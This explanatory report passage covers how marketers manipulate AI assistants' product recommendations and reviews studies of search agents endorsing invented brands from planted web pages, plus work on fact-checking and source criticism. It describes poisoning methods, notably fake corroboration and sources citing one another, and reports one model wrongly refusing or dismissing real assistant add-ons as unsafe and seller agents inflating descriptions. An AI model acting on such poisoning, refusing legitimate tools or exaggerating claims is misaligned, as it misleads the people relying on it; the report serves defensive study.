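A more ordinary tactic is for a company to publish a list of the best products in its field and rank its own first. Allsopp (2025), in *Do Self-Promotional “Best” Lists Boost ChatGPT Visibility?*, examined 26,283 URLs that ChatGPT had used as sources. Recently updated "best" lists were the most prominent kind of page, and some ranked their own publishers first.

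It is less clear how often assistants cite lists whose publishers rank themselves first. Germain told Scientific American that in one study ChatGPT cited such a list in about 44% of cases. Peec AI's *Self-promotional listicles analysis* covers 232,000 citations of software lists between December 2025 and February 2026, and reports that about 11% were self-promotional overall and 4% for ChatGPT. The two figures may count different things, and the large gap suggests that Germain's includes lists whose publishers did not rank themselves first.

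A citation also doesn't guarantee a recommendation. Lily Ray, the search consultant who alerted Germain to the problem, argues in *Why Calling Yourself the Best Could Be Helping Your Competitors Win* that Google seems to cite these lists while recommending the rivals named further down. *Self-Promotional Content Works* (Makosiewicz, 2026) describes an experiment in which the tactic worked at first but later backfired.

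Assistants may also be changing. Seer Interactive's *The Listicle Window Is Closing in AI Search* reports a 30% fall in one month, whereas Peec AI saw no change over 12 weeks, though the two may cover different periods. All these analysts work in marketing or sell tools for it, so they have an interest in persuading companies that AI answers need professional attention.

The market research firm iiMedia valued China's GEO industry at almost 35 billion yuan ($5.1 billion) in 2025, up 67% in a year, The Star reported. A three-month subscription costs 3,600 to 32,800 yuan, according to China Media Project (2026). One seller told CCTV that merchants "poison" AI themselves while hoping nobody else will. The seller also said that some pay to spread damaging claims about rivals, so fabricated criticism is a risk too.

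PPC Land (2026), a marketing news site, summarizes a January 2026 Wall Street Journal investigation of the American trade. One agency has its other clients' websites repeat the same praise for a product, such as the claim that a hot tub is the "highest-rated for sciatica". The agency couldn't help a client that wanted ChatGPT to stop describing it as based in China, because major news outlets had already covered its origins. Established independent coverage seems to offer some protection, but new products don't have such coverage.

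### How the companies responded

Google and OpenAI told Germain that they knew about the problem and were working on it. OpenAI had earlier told the Wall Street Journal that it takes steps to detect and expose low-credibility sources. Google had told the newspaper that its AI features rely on ranking systems with defences against spam built up over years.

On May 15, 2026, Google revised its spam policies to list "attempting to manipulate generative AI responses in Google Search" among the forbidden practices. PPC Land stressed that the change added no new rules, and eWeek's *Google AI Search Manipulation Sparks New Spam Crackdown* quotes Google as saying it had only clarified existing ones. The same month, Google (2026) published a guide for website owners that recommends original content and disputes common beliefs about GEO.

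Search Engine Journal reports that a later spam update covers AI responses. Enforcing the policy is harder because the planted text may be a comment on a community page, and removing the page would also remove the honest comments.

*Chinese Watchdogs Vow to Crack Down on Consumer Rights Breaches* (Zhang, 2026) reports that Chinese regulators promised rigorous investigations after the broadcast. China has no rule specifically for GEO, but Xie Yongjiang, a law professor in Beijing, argued that the practice may already break the country's advertising law, which requires advertisements to be identifiable.

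### One false claim in three settings

In *Evaluating Deep-Search Agents under Hierarchical Web Evidence Poisoning*, Bi, Wang and colleagues (2026) based a controlled test, HAE-GEO, on the Apollo-9 episode. They collected 72,039 real web pages covering eight product categories, then added 770 pages that promoted invented brands. Ten AI agents used this collection to answer 120 consumer questions, with at most ten rounds of searching and reading per question.

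The researchers tested three ways of presenting the same false claim, keeping the question and the invented brand the same. The first version was a bare assertion, like one in a personal post. The second put the claim in a natural-looking guide, ranking or review. The third surrounded it with apparent corroboration, such as ratings, certificates, reports and user feedback. Each version had 770 planted pages, so the researchers could attribute differences to presentation rather than quantity. None of the pages gave the agent hidden instructions.

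For each run, the researchers recorded how far the false claim got:

| Measure | What counts |
|---|---|
| Exposure | A search result or opened page from the planted set shows the agent the invented brand |
| Adoption | Before answering, the agent treats the brand as a candidate or accepts a claim about it |
| Verification | The agent searches for independent evidence about the brand, then opens a new page that isn't planted |
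| Endorsement | The final answer presents the brand favourably, even as "worth considering" |
| Recovery | The agent adopts the brand, then verifies, and does not endorse it |

The main result is the fooled rate:

fooled rate = exposed runs that end in endorsement ÷ all exposed runs

Bi and colleagues ran every test with an ordinary prompt and again with a prompt that told the agent to be cautious about poisoned pages. The table shows the fooled rate for six of the ten models, first with the ordinary prompt and then with the cautionary one.

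| Model | Bare assertion | Natural context | Apparent corroboration |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 29.7% → 17.2% | 38.6% → 19.6% | 51.6% → 33.3% |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 33.3% → 33.3% | 47.6% → 49.2% | 46.8% → 42.9% |
| Kimi K3 | 37.5% → 10.9% | 32.3% → 24.2% | 35.9% → 18.8% |
| Qwen3.8-27B | 26.6% → 25.0% | 45.2% → 24.6% | 31.7% → 23.4% |
| DeepSeek V4 Flash | 35.9% → 18.8% | 37.7% → 30.6% | 43.8% → 37.5% |
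| GLM-4.7-Flash | 59.4% → 54.7% | 63.8% → 51.7% | 65.1% → 46.8% |

With the ordinary prompt, the average across all ten models rises from 43% for a bare assertion to 48% in a natural context and 51% with apparent corroboration. Not every model follows this pattern, and small differences mean little because, judging from the percentages, each cell has only about 60 exposed questions.

The effect is clearer in how well the agents recognized bad evidence, which another model, GPT-5.5, graded from 0 to 2. With the ordinary prompt, the average grade fell from 1.02 for bare assertions to 0.33 for corroborated ones. Bi and colleagues call this the "corroboration trap".

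### Why more checking helped only partly

The cautionary prompt raised the verification rate from about 2% of exposed runs to about 17%. It also lowered endorsement, but corroboration still made endorsement more likely. Cautioned agents endorsed the invented brand in 28.6% of runs after a bare assertion, 36.3% in a natural context and 38.6% with corroboration. They verified at nearly the same rate in all three settings (17.1%, 17.1% and 17.2%), so how often they checked does not explain why corroborated pages were more persuasive.

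Bi and colleagues conclude that checking corrected the agents less often when the false claim looked well supported. Among cautioned runs in which the agent adopted the brand and then verified it, 81.8% ended in recovery after a bare assertion, compared with 66.7% in each of the other settings. But those percentages come from 11, 9 and 3 runs, far too few to support the conclusion.

The larger problem is probably the 83% of runs in which the agent verified nothing. If the verified runs alone explained the ten-point rise in endorsement, the endorsement rate among them would have had to rise by almost 60 points. It seems more likely that corroboration also raised endorsement among agents that never looked elsewhere, perhaps because the planted page already appeared to contain the checks.

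Even an agent that looks elsewhere may learn little. Honest publishers are unlikely to write that an invented brand doesn't exist, so the agent finds only pages that don't mention it. Most of those pages wouldn't mention a real product launched last month either. The agent has to judge how surprising the absence is, as it does when it can't find an independent test.

Recognizing bad evidence didn't always stop a model from endorsing the brand. With the cautionary prompt, Claude Opus 4.8 averaged 1.92 out of 2 for recognition across the three settings, but still endorsed the invented brand in a third of its corroborated cases. Some of these answers may have included a warning, since "worth considering" counts as an endorsement.

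Reasoning before answering helped both models tested. With the cautionary prompt, it cut Qwen3.8-27B's fooled rate from 43.3% to 23.5% and Kimi K3's from 30.1% to 21.3%. Letting these models search repeatedly also reduced endorsement, compared with giving them the top pages from a single search, but it did not consistently help them recognize what was wrong with the evidence.

Caution also added an average of 1.8 searches or page visits per question and increased token use, which usually determines the price, by 24.5%. For Claude Opus 4.8, token use rose by 52%. GLM-4.7-Flash also used more tokens but still endorsed the invented brand about half the time.

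When the collection contained planted pages, the cautious prompt also made all ten models' answers less useful, by 0.01 to 0.27 points on a two-point scale. Part of this loss may not be real, because the judge did not know which brands were invented and may have given agents credit for recommending products that don't exist. With the ordinary prompt, every model scored higher for usefulness with the planted pages than without them. On the clean collection, the cautious prompt raised the usefulness score for four models, lowered it for five and left one unchanged.

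### Several sources or one source repeated

Chen, Ren and colleagues (2026), in *How Much Can We Trust LLM Search Agents?*, used a system called SearchGEO to test 13 models on 44 questions about health, finance, law and consumer technology. They replaced the first search result, or the first three, with pages promoting a particular product or service. An attack succeeded if the model's final answer recommended that product or service.

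Claude Sonnet 4.6 never did, and GPT-5.4-mini did in 0.8% of cases. At the other end, Gemini 3 Flash recommended the target in 31.4%. The average was 13.4%, but it depended heavily on the kind of attack:

| What the agent found | Average success across 13 models |
|---|---|
| Hidden instructions in a page | 0.3% |
| Hidden false facts in a page | 2.4% |
| A misleading snippet for a neutral page | 1.2% |
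| One page imitating an institution | 14.2% |
| Three apparently independent sources that agree | 24.8% |
| Three sources that cite one another | 37.2% |

The most effective attacks gave the model false evidence without any instructions. Chen, Ren and colleagues suggest that these attacks worked because safety training has taught models to refuse suspicious instructions.

The researchers then varied the number of planted results shown to Gemini 3 Flash, the most vulnerable model. The attack succeeded 39% of the time with one source, 55% with two apparently independent sources, and 77% with three. Repeating one institution's page up to three times, or changing its position in the results, made almost no difference. In some studies of copied news reports, models also responded more to several outlets' names than to repetition from one outlet, and an attacker can easily invent several names.

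When the sources cited one another, 15.0% of the failed attacks still moved the answer noticeably toward the attacker's claim. The figure was 2.5% for hidden instructions, which almost never worked, so 2.5% is a rough estimate of how often answers would shift this much anyway.

Prompting models to scrutinize sources and cross-check claims reduced the success rate in all three models the researchers tried this on, including from 31.4% to 24.6% for Gemini 3 Flash and from 17.4% to 6.1% for MiniMax M2.7.

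Models from the same company can perform very differently on the two benchmarks. Claude Sonnet 4.6 was never fooled in SearchGEO, while the newer Claude Opus 4.8 endorsed invented brands in 30 to 52% of exposed HAE-GEO runs with the ordinary prompt. This doesn't show that newer models are worse, because HAE-GEO counts weaker recommendations, and an unfamiliar brand is less out of place on a shopping list than in advice about a legal problem. Both studies measure what happens after a planted page reaches the assistant, not how often planted pages reach assistants on the open web. The strongest models available today came out after both sets of tests.

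### Rejecting real products

A model can avoid every fabricated product by rejecting anything it doesn't recognize. Chen, Ren and colleagues tested for this mistake using OpenClaw, a real open-source AI assistant that users extend with add-ons called skills. They asked Claude Sonnet 4.6 and GPT-5.4-mini to recommend skills for ten high-stakes tasks, first with ordinary search results and then with three planted sources promoting an invented skill.

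With the ordinary results, Claude gave no useful answer in any of the ten cases, and in eight it wrongly dismissed OpenClaw or its skills as fabricated or unsafe. GPT-5.4-mini gave a reasonable answer every time. With the planted sources, Claude again refused all ten, while GPT-5.4-mini accepted the invented skill all ten times and gave the command to install it. The newer GPT-5.5 accepted invented skills in 16 of 18 cases across OpenClaw and two other systems.

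GPT-5.4-mini's failure is surprising given its 0.8% in the main test. It searched very little in that test, and the researchers suspect that GPT models rely more on prior knowledge, which would protect them only in familiar markets. Claude's refusals were also narrow. It rejected none of eight ordinary developer tools, and it stopped dismissing OpenClaw when the task involved only reading information, not acting on it.

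False rejections matter because most unfamiliar products are real. If 20 of 1,000 unfamiliar products were invented, a suspicious assistant that rejected 95% of the invented ones and 20% of the real ones would reject 19 invented products and 196 real ones. More than nine in ten of its rejections would be mistakes. These numbers are illustrative. An assistant would make the same kind of mistake if it called Donut Lab's battery a hoax because few independent pages mention it, since VTT has measured the cell.

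### A better result with political falsehoods

Chatbots have done better against some deliberate falsehoods. For *We tested how AI chatbots would handle foreign propaganda*, NPR and NewsGuard, a company that rates news sources, tested six chatbots with web access in July 2026. They asked each chatbot one neutral and one leading question about each of 15 false stories spread by Russia, China and Iran.

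The chatbots debunked the stories about three-quarters of the time. All six rejected the premise when asked why Ukraine had bombed a historic monastery that Russia had in fact shelled. They left the falsehoods unchallenged less often than pages of ordinary search results did. AI summaries above search results did worse. Google's summaries debunked most of the stories, while Bing's failed on most of them.

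Some answers analyze sources in the way a technology claim requires. When asked about a petition in Taiwan, ChatGPT pointed out that the reported number of signatures seemed to come from Chinese state media and affiliated accounts, not from audited data. An assistant could make the same point about a battery lifespan figure that comes from the manufacturer rather than from independent tests.

The comparison with marketing is limited because NewsGuard had already published or prepared a fact-check of every story, and news organizations had covered many of the events. A new product may have no similar coverage. Morgan Wack, a researcher at the University of Zurich, told NPR that AI tools give inaccurate information more often when questionable sources are plentiful and reliable ones scarce. Most product launches meet those conditions. Google objected that the test questions were rare and that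 some answers counted as failures had included useful context.

### Real products with inflated descriptions

Ordinary marketing differs from these fabrications because the product exists and the company may believe what it says. An assistant can expose Apollo-9 just by establishing that nobody makes or sells it. Donut Lab's battery passes that check, and much of its supporting evidence would also prove authentic, since VTT is a real laboratory that took real measurements. The assistant still has to find out whether those measurements cover the claim. A model trained only to spot fakes could accept the battery's claimed lifespan because every page about it is authentic.

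Exaggeration lies between the two. *Toolflation* (Tang, Bai and colleagues, 2026) studied how exaggeration develops when AI agents write the advertising. The researchers first ran 20 real programs that collect data from Amazon or Instagram to find out what each could deliver. An AI agent then wrote a description of each program after seeing one real example of its output. The agent's only goal was to get buyers to select the program more often. The prompt neither encouraged exaggeration nor asked for honesty. Other agents then chose programs from the descriptions alone.

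All five seller models inflated the descriptions. On Amazon, the original descriptions advertised an average of 0.4 kinds of data that the program usually failed to return. After 19 rounds of rewriting, the average rose to between 0.9 and 1.6 for four of the models and to 5.6 for Gemini 3.8 Flash.

Mild exaggeration did buyers little harm. In 11 of the 16 markets where the four models other than Gemini 3.8 Flash were the sellers, buyers chose a suitable program more often than with the original descriptions, probably because the new ones listed more of what each program could do. With Gemini as the seller, the descriptions became nearly identical, and buyers often picked whichever program came first. Their success rate on Amazon fell from 88–89% to about 30%, close to the 28% expected from random choice.

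The Gemini sellers exaggerated only mildly once a sentence was added asking them to claim only what their programs returned. But vendors have little reason to add that sentence, and buyers can't see whether they did. The buyers in this experiment had no reviews or company names to consult, so exaggeration may do less harm in real markets.

Tang and colleagues recommend that marketplaces show records of what each program returned when someone ran it. This works well for software that runs in seconds, but much less well for a battery's lifespan, which takes much longer to test. Until someone completes a test, an honest company and one that exaggerates can publish the same description.

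## Checking a technology claim with fact-checking systems

Researchers have built systems that check written claims against evidence, and an AI research assistant could run one before repeating a company's description of its product. Most of these systems decide whether a set of documents supports a claim. If all the documents come from the company, a system can work as intended and still approve a claim that no outsider has tested.

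### From a sentence to a verdict

An automated fact-checker starts by splitting a text into separate claims and rewriting each so that it makes sense on its own, for example by replacing "our battery" with the product's name. It writes questions whose answers would help settle the claim, searches for documents and extracts the relevant passages. It then gives a verdict, usually "supported", "refuted", "not enough evidence" or "conflicting evidence". The last category often includes cherry-picking, where someone selects true facts to give a false impression.

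*The Automatic Verification of Image-Text Claims (AVerImaTeC) Shared Task* (Cao, Deng and colleagues, 2026) describes a basic fact-checking system for claims that combine a picture and text. Gemini 2.0 Flash, an old model, writes five questions about each claim, guided by examples of questions that people asked about similar claims. It answers the text questions from the 30 most relevant passages, then chooses a verdict and writes a justification.

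Much of this work began with FEVER, a collection of 185,445 claims. Annotators took sentences from the introductions of popular Wikipedia pages, altered them and labelled each one as supported, refuted or lacking enough information. The best system in *FEVER* (2018) was 31.87% accurate. The task was still easier than real fact-checking, because 87% of the claims needed only one Wikipedia page, according to *CFEVER* (2024). Early collections like this also assumed that Wikipedia was trustworthy (Nichols, Schlichtkrull and Ousidhoum, *MEDIAREF*, 2026), so systems trained on them weren't trained to consider who wrote the evidence.

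AVeriTeC, released in 2023, replaced the altered sentences with 4,568 real claims that 50 fact-checking organisations had examined (*ClaimCheck*, 2025). Systems had to find their evidence on the web. In the 2025 competition, a correct verdict earned credit only if the evidence behind it was good enough (*Team HUMANE at AVeriTeC 2025*, 2025). The winner scored 0.33 out of 1 on 1,000 new claims (*AIC CTU@FEVER 8*, 2025). The 2026 competition, which Cao and colleagues describe, used claims with pictures, and its winner scored 0.5455, against 0.1136 for the baseline system. The two winning scores come from different kinds of claims, so they don't show how much the systems improved in a year.

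They also reveal little about technology claims. Of the 352 test claims in 2026, 78% were false and only 1.4% were numerical. The organisers allowed only evidence published before each claim, so that systems couldn't look up the answer in a later fact-check. That rule is sensible for a competition, but it would exclude nearly all independent tests of new products, because they appear after the company's announcement.

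The right verdict on an untested technology is usually "not enough evidence", which fact-checking systems handle badly. *How Robust Are Automated Fact-Checking Systems?* (2026) reports that on AVeriTeC, a system called Sanctuary scored 0.83 for refuted claims and 0.73 for supported ones, but 0.19 for claims without enough evidence and 0.18 for claims with conflicting evidence. Random guessing scored 0.13 and 0.14 on the last two. Telling systems to give the "not enough evidence" verdict more often wouldn't necessarily help, because language models already gave it too often on scientific and informal claims. Some of the low scores may also understate how well the systems perform, since most of the failures came from problems with the human labels.

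### One sentence through the pipeline

Suppose a start-up advertises that "our chip uses 90% less energy". A fact-checking system replaces "our chip" with the product's name and generates a question about how much energy the chip uses. Its search returns the company's white paper, which reports that the chip used 5 joules on a task for which another chip used 50, and two articles that repeat the figure. Because this evidence matches the claim, the system labels the claim "supported".

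Under the usual definitions, that verdict is correct. *Novel Claim or Déjà Vu?* (2026) defines a supported claim as one backed by the arguments and evidence presented. The evidence doesn't have to be true or come from an independent source. *Jev-as-a-Judge for RAG Claim Verification* (2026) similarly instructs GPT-6 Astra to judge "only from the supplied evidence" and to ignore outside knowledge.

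Without this restriction, a model might fill gaps from memory and approve a claim that its documents don't support, and a reader could not trace the mistake. But if the system gives the model only the relevant passage, the restriction also prevents the model from using anything it knows about the company. Wan and colleagues also gave their models passages without the author's name when they studied which web pages persuade models.

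The same thing can happen when researchers grade finished reports. *Deep FinResearch Bench* (Haque, Papadimitriou and colleagues, 2026) extracts each claim from an AI-written investment report and checks whether the cited page supports it. This catches invented figures and misread pages, but a report that copied the chip company's figure accurately and cited the white paper would pass.

Stricter rules for the verdict solve part of the problem. *Jev-as-a-Judge* rejects a claim that is broader than its evidence, so a model following this rule should not accept a general claim about energy use based on a result from one task. *An Experimental Study of Hybrid Retrieval, NLI and Open-source LLMs* (2026) instructs models to check units, experimental conditions, comparisons and qualifiers. However, its models receive only the five most relevant sentences, so they may not see which task was tested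 if the white paper names it in an appendix.

*Do More Roles or Larger Models Improve LLM Fact-Checking?* (2026) adds a rule that copied passages must not outweigh conflicting evidence just because there are more of them. The rule would stop the two articles from outweighing a laboratory's contrary result, but it makes no difference to the claim about the chip, because nobody has published such a result.

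### Vague comparisons, missing baselines and promises

The advertisement also omits the baseline for its claim that the chip uses 90% less energy. In the white paper, the baseline is a chip that used 50 joules. If that chip is five years old and a current rival uses 8 joules, the new chip uses about 38% less energy than the rival. If the old chip accounted for 30% of a server's energy, replacing it would cut the server's total by 27%. All three percentages could come from accurate measurements, but a buyer would draw a different conclusion from each.

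Some wordings are harder to check than others:

| Advertised claim | What the reader lacks | Likely result |
|---|---|---|
| "Uses 90% less energy" | The baseline and the task | Supported, if the system accepts the white paper's comparison |
| "Uses up to 90% less energy" | The typical saving | Supported by one favourable run |
| "Dramatically more efficient" | Any figure or threshold | No verdict, or one that depends on the model's idea of "dramatically" |
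| "Will cut data-centre energy use by 90% by 2030" | An outcome, which doesn't exist yet | Not enough evidence |

A fact-checker could handle the first two by asking for the missing details before searching for an answer. If it can't find the baseline, it should withhold a verdict on the advertised claim, even if it can confirm a narrower claim about the white paper's test.

Ding, Nannapaneni and colleagues (2026) point out in *Autonomous Research Agents* that common measures of a report's factual accuracy miss claims that are too vague to check. A report could give a chip's size, price and launch date correctly, call the chip "dramatically more efficient" and receive a perfect score, even though the score doesn't cover the efficiency claim that a buyer cares about.

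A system can confirm that a company made a promise and look for evidence that the company is on course, but it can't verify the outcome until the promised date arrives. Researchers have begun to treat checking promises as a separate task. *Do Companies Deliver on Their IPO Claims?* (2026), which is about companies selling shares to the public for the first time, cites a multilingual dataset for verifying corporate promises. If an assistant marks a promise as "supported" because it appears again in the company's annual report, the assistant has confirmed only that the company repeated it.

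### Adding questions about the source

The fact-checker asked how much energy the chip uses, but not who measured it. Asking who measured it is part of what historians and journalists call source criticism. Before deciding how to use a document, they look into who produced it, who paid for it and what the author wanted.

*AutoVerifier* (2026) applies the idea to a paper that claimed a "runtime quantum advantage". Its system extracted people, companies and products from documents and traced the connections between them. IBM had supplied the quantum processor, owned the conventional software used for comparison, hosted the commercial product and co-written the benchmark, so no part of the evidence was independent of IBM. The product had also gone on sale two months before the paper appeared, which *AutoVerifier* treats as a sign of commercial motives. The timing is weak evidence, since a company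 with a working product would also want to publish. But the list of IBM's roles shows what an outsider would need to replace to run an independent test.

*Generating Media Background Checks for Automated Source Critical Reasoning* (Schlichtkrull, 2024) proposed adding a short profile of each source, called a media background check, to the evidence. The profile covers matters such as ownership, funding, known biases and failed fact-checks. Schlichtkrull collected 6,709 human-written examples from the website Media Bias/Fact Check and had language models write their own, with and without web searches.

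Schlichtkrull tested background checks with 11 researchers and 20 questions on which two easily found web pages disagreed. When the researchers answered questions themselves, the checks lowered the average difficulty of deciding which page to trust from 2.88 to 1.95 on a scale from 1 to 5. In a second test, GPT-4 answered questions from one page at a time, with or without a background check. The researchers preferred the answer written with the check 165 times and the other answer 26 times, with 29 ties. They also rated the answers written with checks as less misleading, at 1.57 out of 5 compared with 2.58.

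These differences are large, but they measure what readers preferred, and all the readers worked on language technology. Ge, Wu and colleagues (2025), in *Resolving Conflicting Evidence in Automated Fact-Checking*, measured accuracy instead and found much smaller effects. They used 611 claims for which GPT-4 had found web pages on both sides, and gave three open models expert-written backgrounds on the sources. The backgrounds raised accuracy by 0.8 to 2.3 percentage points when the models answered directly. Removing untrustworthy sources first made almost no difference, and ranking passages partly by credibility lowered accuracy in all three models. Ge and colleagues suggest that a single credibility score discards too much of the background, and that the most credible source may not have the most relevant evidence.

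Even with the improvement, the best model scored about as well as a system that always answered "no", which would have been right on 486 of the 611 claims (79.5%). In a small trial, four researchers judged claims with 49.5% accuracy without backgrounds and 50.3% with them. Background checks may make readers more comfortable with their decisions without making those decisions much better.

The checks are also hard to write automatically. Nichols and colleagues had eight models profile 200 news outlets, with access to 21,921 documents about them. Every model recovered less than 30% of the facts in the human-written profiles. GPT-5-mini recovered 27.8% with the documents and 24.8% from memory alone. The scoring method misses some correct facts, so the true figures are probably higher. But a profile that leaves out an outlet's owner could be worse than no profile if the assistant assumes it is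 complete.

A profile of the start-up would add little when checking a technology claim, because everyone knows that the start-up sells the chip. A profile would be more useful for a trade magazine that earns its money from chip advertisements, or a laboratory whose main customer is the start-up. The profile would also have to address the particular claim, since *Verified Misguidance* (2026) points out that a page can suit one question and not another.

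### Recognising a false claim and using it anyway

A model that can check a source may still not do so while writing a report. Zhu, Li and colleagues (2026) tested this in *Is Deep Research Reliable?*, published in July. They invented a false conclusion for each of 100 research tasks and generated documents supporting it in the style of papers, news articles, blogs and social media posts. Five models with web search then checked every document, and the researchers kept only the 5,933 that all five identified as misleading.

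Three of the five models, DeepSeek-V4 Pro, Qwen3.5-397B and Intern-S1-Pro, then ran two open-source deep research systems. None of the reports adopted the false conclusions without planted documents, but an average of 54.7% did when one planted document was among the available sources. The researchers counted a report as adopting a conclusion only if it endorsed the conclusion as its own rather than just mentioning it.

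Misleading documents still influenced long reports by models that had recognised every one of them as misleading. Recognition was perfect partly because Zhu and colleagues discarded any document that fooled a checker, so the result doesn't show that these models can spot every false document on the web. But it does rule out the simplest explanation for the documents' influence, which is that they were too convincing for the models to detect.

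Adding more documents raised adoption little. It peaked at 61.0% with three documents and was 58.3% with five. Presentation mattered more. With three documents, adoption was 61.0% when they looked like scientific papers and 37.5% when they looked like social media posts. Company white papers that imitate scientific papers could benefit from the same preference, though the study didn't include any.

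Timing had the largest effect. Documents that arrived at the start of the research misled 40.5% of reports, compared with 85.5% for those that arrived just before the final writing. Later searches may have displaced some of the early documents. An assistant that makes one last search to fill a gap in its report should therefore check the result at least as carefully as its earlier sources.

Gemini Deep Research had a similar problem. One document misled it in 27% of its reports, and three misled it in 54%. Zhu and colleagues gave it the documents as local files because they couldn't alter its search results, and it may give more weight to files from a user than to pages it finds itself. Documents from obscure institutions misled it in only 8% of reports.

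The researchers tried two remedies on one of the open-source systems, which had adopted the false conclusion in 60 to 76% of reports, depending on the model. Telling the system to treat information as unverified until it found primary or independent support reduced the rate to between 37 and 57%. Having a second agent check the finished report claim by claim reduced it to between 20 and 58%. Using both worked best for two of the models, but with Intern-S1-Pro the system still adopted the false conclusion in 62% of reports, more than with either remedy alone.

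The second agent searched the same sources as the first, including the planted documents, so it could find one again and accept it as confirmation. A fact-checker that searches for "90% less energy" could likewise find the white paper the report had already used. It would do better to exclude the original source and anything that draws on it, then see whether any evidence remains. Agents may also fail to check at all. When Bi and colleagues warned agents about poisoned pages, the agents verified the suspicious brand in only about one run in six.

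### Whether the test could have supported the claim

A reader can sometimes assess a claim without finding another source by checking whether the company's own test could support it. For example, VTT discharged Donut Lab's cell twice, which could not show that the cell lasts 100,000 cycles, however accurate the instruments were.

*Certifying Compressed Language Models* (Singh, 2026), an audit from August, applies this kind of check to software. Developers compress language models by storing their numbers with less precision, which makes the models cheaper to run, and often announce that the compressed version performs as well as the original. To support that claim, they need to state how large a difference would still count as equal, then test both versions on enough questions to rule out anything larger. Failing to find a difference isn't enough, because a small test would miss a real one.

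Similar scores can also hide large changes. In one of Singh's experiments, two compressed versions of the same model answered 1,000 mathematics problems and scored within 0.58 percentage points of each other. But on 17.7% of the problems, one version was right and the other wrong. These disagreements nearly cancelled out in the totals. The number of questions needed depends on how often the two models disagree (d) and the largest acceptable difference (m):

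questions needed ≈ 6.18 × d ÷ m²

The 6.18 comes from requiring an 80% chance of confirming that two truly equal models are equal, with a 5% risk of wrongly approving a pair that differ by m. With d = 0.177 and m = 0.02 (two percentage points), the test needs about 2,730 questions, nearly three times as many as it had. Reducing the acceptable difference to one percentage point would quadruple the number of questions needed.

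Singh collected 17 claims of equality from research papers, official model descriptions and vendors' documentation. One dropped out because the quotation recorded for it did not appear in the source. For the remaining 16, the audit found:

| Check | Result |
|---|---|
| Stated an acceptable difference in advance | 0 of 16 |
| Released the answers to each question for the tasks in the claim | 0 of 16 |
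| Reported enough for Singh's calculation | 11 of 16 |
| Used enough questions for a two-point difference | 10 of those 11 |

The last row shows that most of the tests Singh could assess were large enough. The eleventh test used 1,838 questions, fewer than the estimated 2,010 required, but it would have been large enough if Singh's estimate of how often the models disagree had been slightly lower. Singh had to estimate that rate for every claim because no source reported it.

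Singh does not call any of the claims false, and some are very probably true. But outsiders can't confirm them without the individual answers, which are needed to calculate how often the two models disagreed. Publishing those answers would take a file of a few megabytes. Three sources had released such files, but for tasks other than the ones in their claims. A research assistant could easily see "outputs available" and assume that the result could be checked.

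The audit is small and doesn't estimate how common these problems are across the field, but its method should transfer well to other technologies. For the chip, an assistant could check the number of chips and runs, how much the results varied, and whether the company chose the task before seeing the results. A modest test could detect a saving as large as 90%, but a claim that the chip is "just as accurate as a conventional processor" would need a much bigger test.

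### How well models judge the strength of evidence

Most evidence can't be checked with a formula, as in Singh's check, and requires judgement. *Do Language Models Know What Compelling Scientific Evidence Looks Like?* (Igoe, Grand et al., 2026) tested whether models have that judgement in biology. The researchers gave models a hypothesis, such as that a drug reduces the activity of a gene in a certain type of cancer cell, and then showed them up to 16 results from related experiments. The models estimated the probability that the hypothesis was true. The researchers knew the answer from an experiment that they had withheld from the models.

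Claude Opus 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol could tell stronger hypotheses from weaker ones, with AUCs of 0.75 and 0.74, where 0.5 is chance. But neither model's probabilities were significantly more accurate than answering 50% every time. Accuracy was measured as the average squared gap between the stated probability and the outcome (1 for true, 0 for false), so answering 50% every time scores 0.25.

The test design may explain part of this. Igoe and colleagues arranged for exactly half the hypotheses to be true, and the models' estimates were generally too low. Low estimates could be reasonable in the real world, if most drugs have no effect on most genes, but they lose points in this test. Telling models to start from 50% made their probabilities somewhat more accurate but made them worse at ranking the hypotheses.

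A second result, which doesn't depend on the starting point, is that all the models changed their estimates too much in response to new evidence. The worst, a small open model answering without reasoning, made changes about eight times too large in log-odds. At that rate, it would treat the company announcement in the earlier example, which had a likelihood ratio of 1.19, as though the ratio were nearly 4. The two frontier models overreacted less. Training helped considerably, and one version of the small model scored 0.177 and reached an AUC of 0.82, better than either frontier model.

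The training may not carry over to batteries or chips. When the researchers trained a model on two areas of biology and tested it on a third, its probabilities stayed on roughly the right scale, but it lost much of its ability to tell which hypotheses were true, which seems to require knowledge of the subject. The experiments also used short, standardised summaries of results, with no advertising language or sponsor. Igoe and colleagues suggest testing the effect of conflicts of interest in future work.

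### The missing benchmark

A complete check of the chip claim would establish that the assistant's sentence matches the cited document, that the relevant passage supports the sentence, and that the people who produced the passage are a reliable source for it. Ding and colleagues surveyed research agents in August 2026 and found that no current benchmark tests all three.

Benchmarks exist for the separate parts of this task, and models still make many mistakes on them. Ding and colleagues report that F1, a score that combines missed cases and false alarms, levels off at around 80% even for models trained to judge whether a source supports a sentence. In systematic reviews, where researchers gather and compare all the studies on a question, frontier models reached an F1 of only about 67% when extracting details from papers. Another study in the survey found that models grounded their statements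 in evidence less accurately when they worked from full papers (83.8%) than from abstracts (92.9%). The lower accuracy on full papers is a problem for checking technology claims, because abstracts rarely identify who supplied the sample or paid for the test.

A benchmark for the whole fact-checking process would need cases in which an assistant accurately cites the seller's own material, such as a white paper. The assistant would earn credit for the citation but none for independent verification.

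## How the claim is worded in the final answer

An assistant can work out who tested a battery but leave that information out of its answer. Suppose it notes that Donut Lab says its battery will last 100,000 cycles. It may then write "the battery lasts 100,000 cycles" and cite a magazine that copied the figure from the company. If it also omits that nobody has tested the lifespan, the claim will look verified to the reader.

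### How "the company says" disappears

*FACTWASH* (Kwon, 2026) describes an agent that hears from a user that "someone said" Alice had been promoted. The agent's memory system records that Alice became an administrator, and a later step gives her access she shouldn't have. Kwon calls this factwashing, where a rewrite keeps the claim but drops who said it and how sure they were. Common measures of factual accuracy don't catch it because they check only whether the claim matches the source.

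Research assistants can lose a claim's attribution when they condense pages into notes and notes into a report. It's hard to say how often this happens. In Kwon's labelled examples, 55% of the memories made from conversational hearsay were faulty, compared with 7% from business email. But 27 of the 29 faulty memories added something the source didn't support, so these rates are weak evidence of how often attribution is lost.

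Software also has trouble detecting when an attribution has been lost. Kwon's word list found only 49% of the attributions in political news articles, because English has too many ways to indicate who said something. On a smaller sample, the word list found 45% and a language model found 60%.

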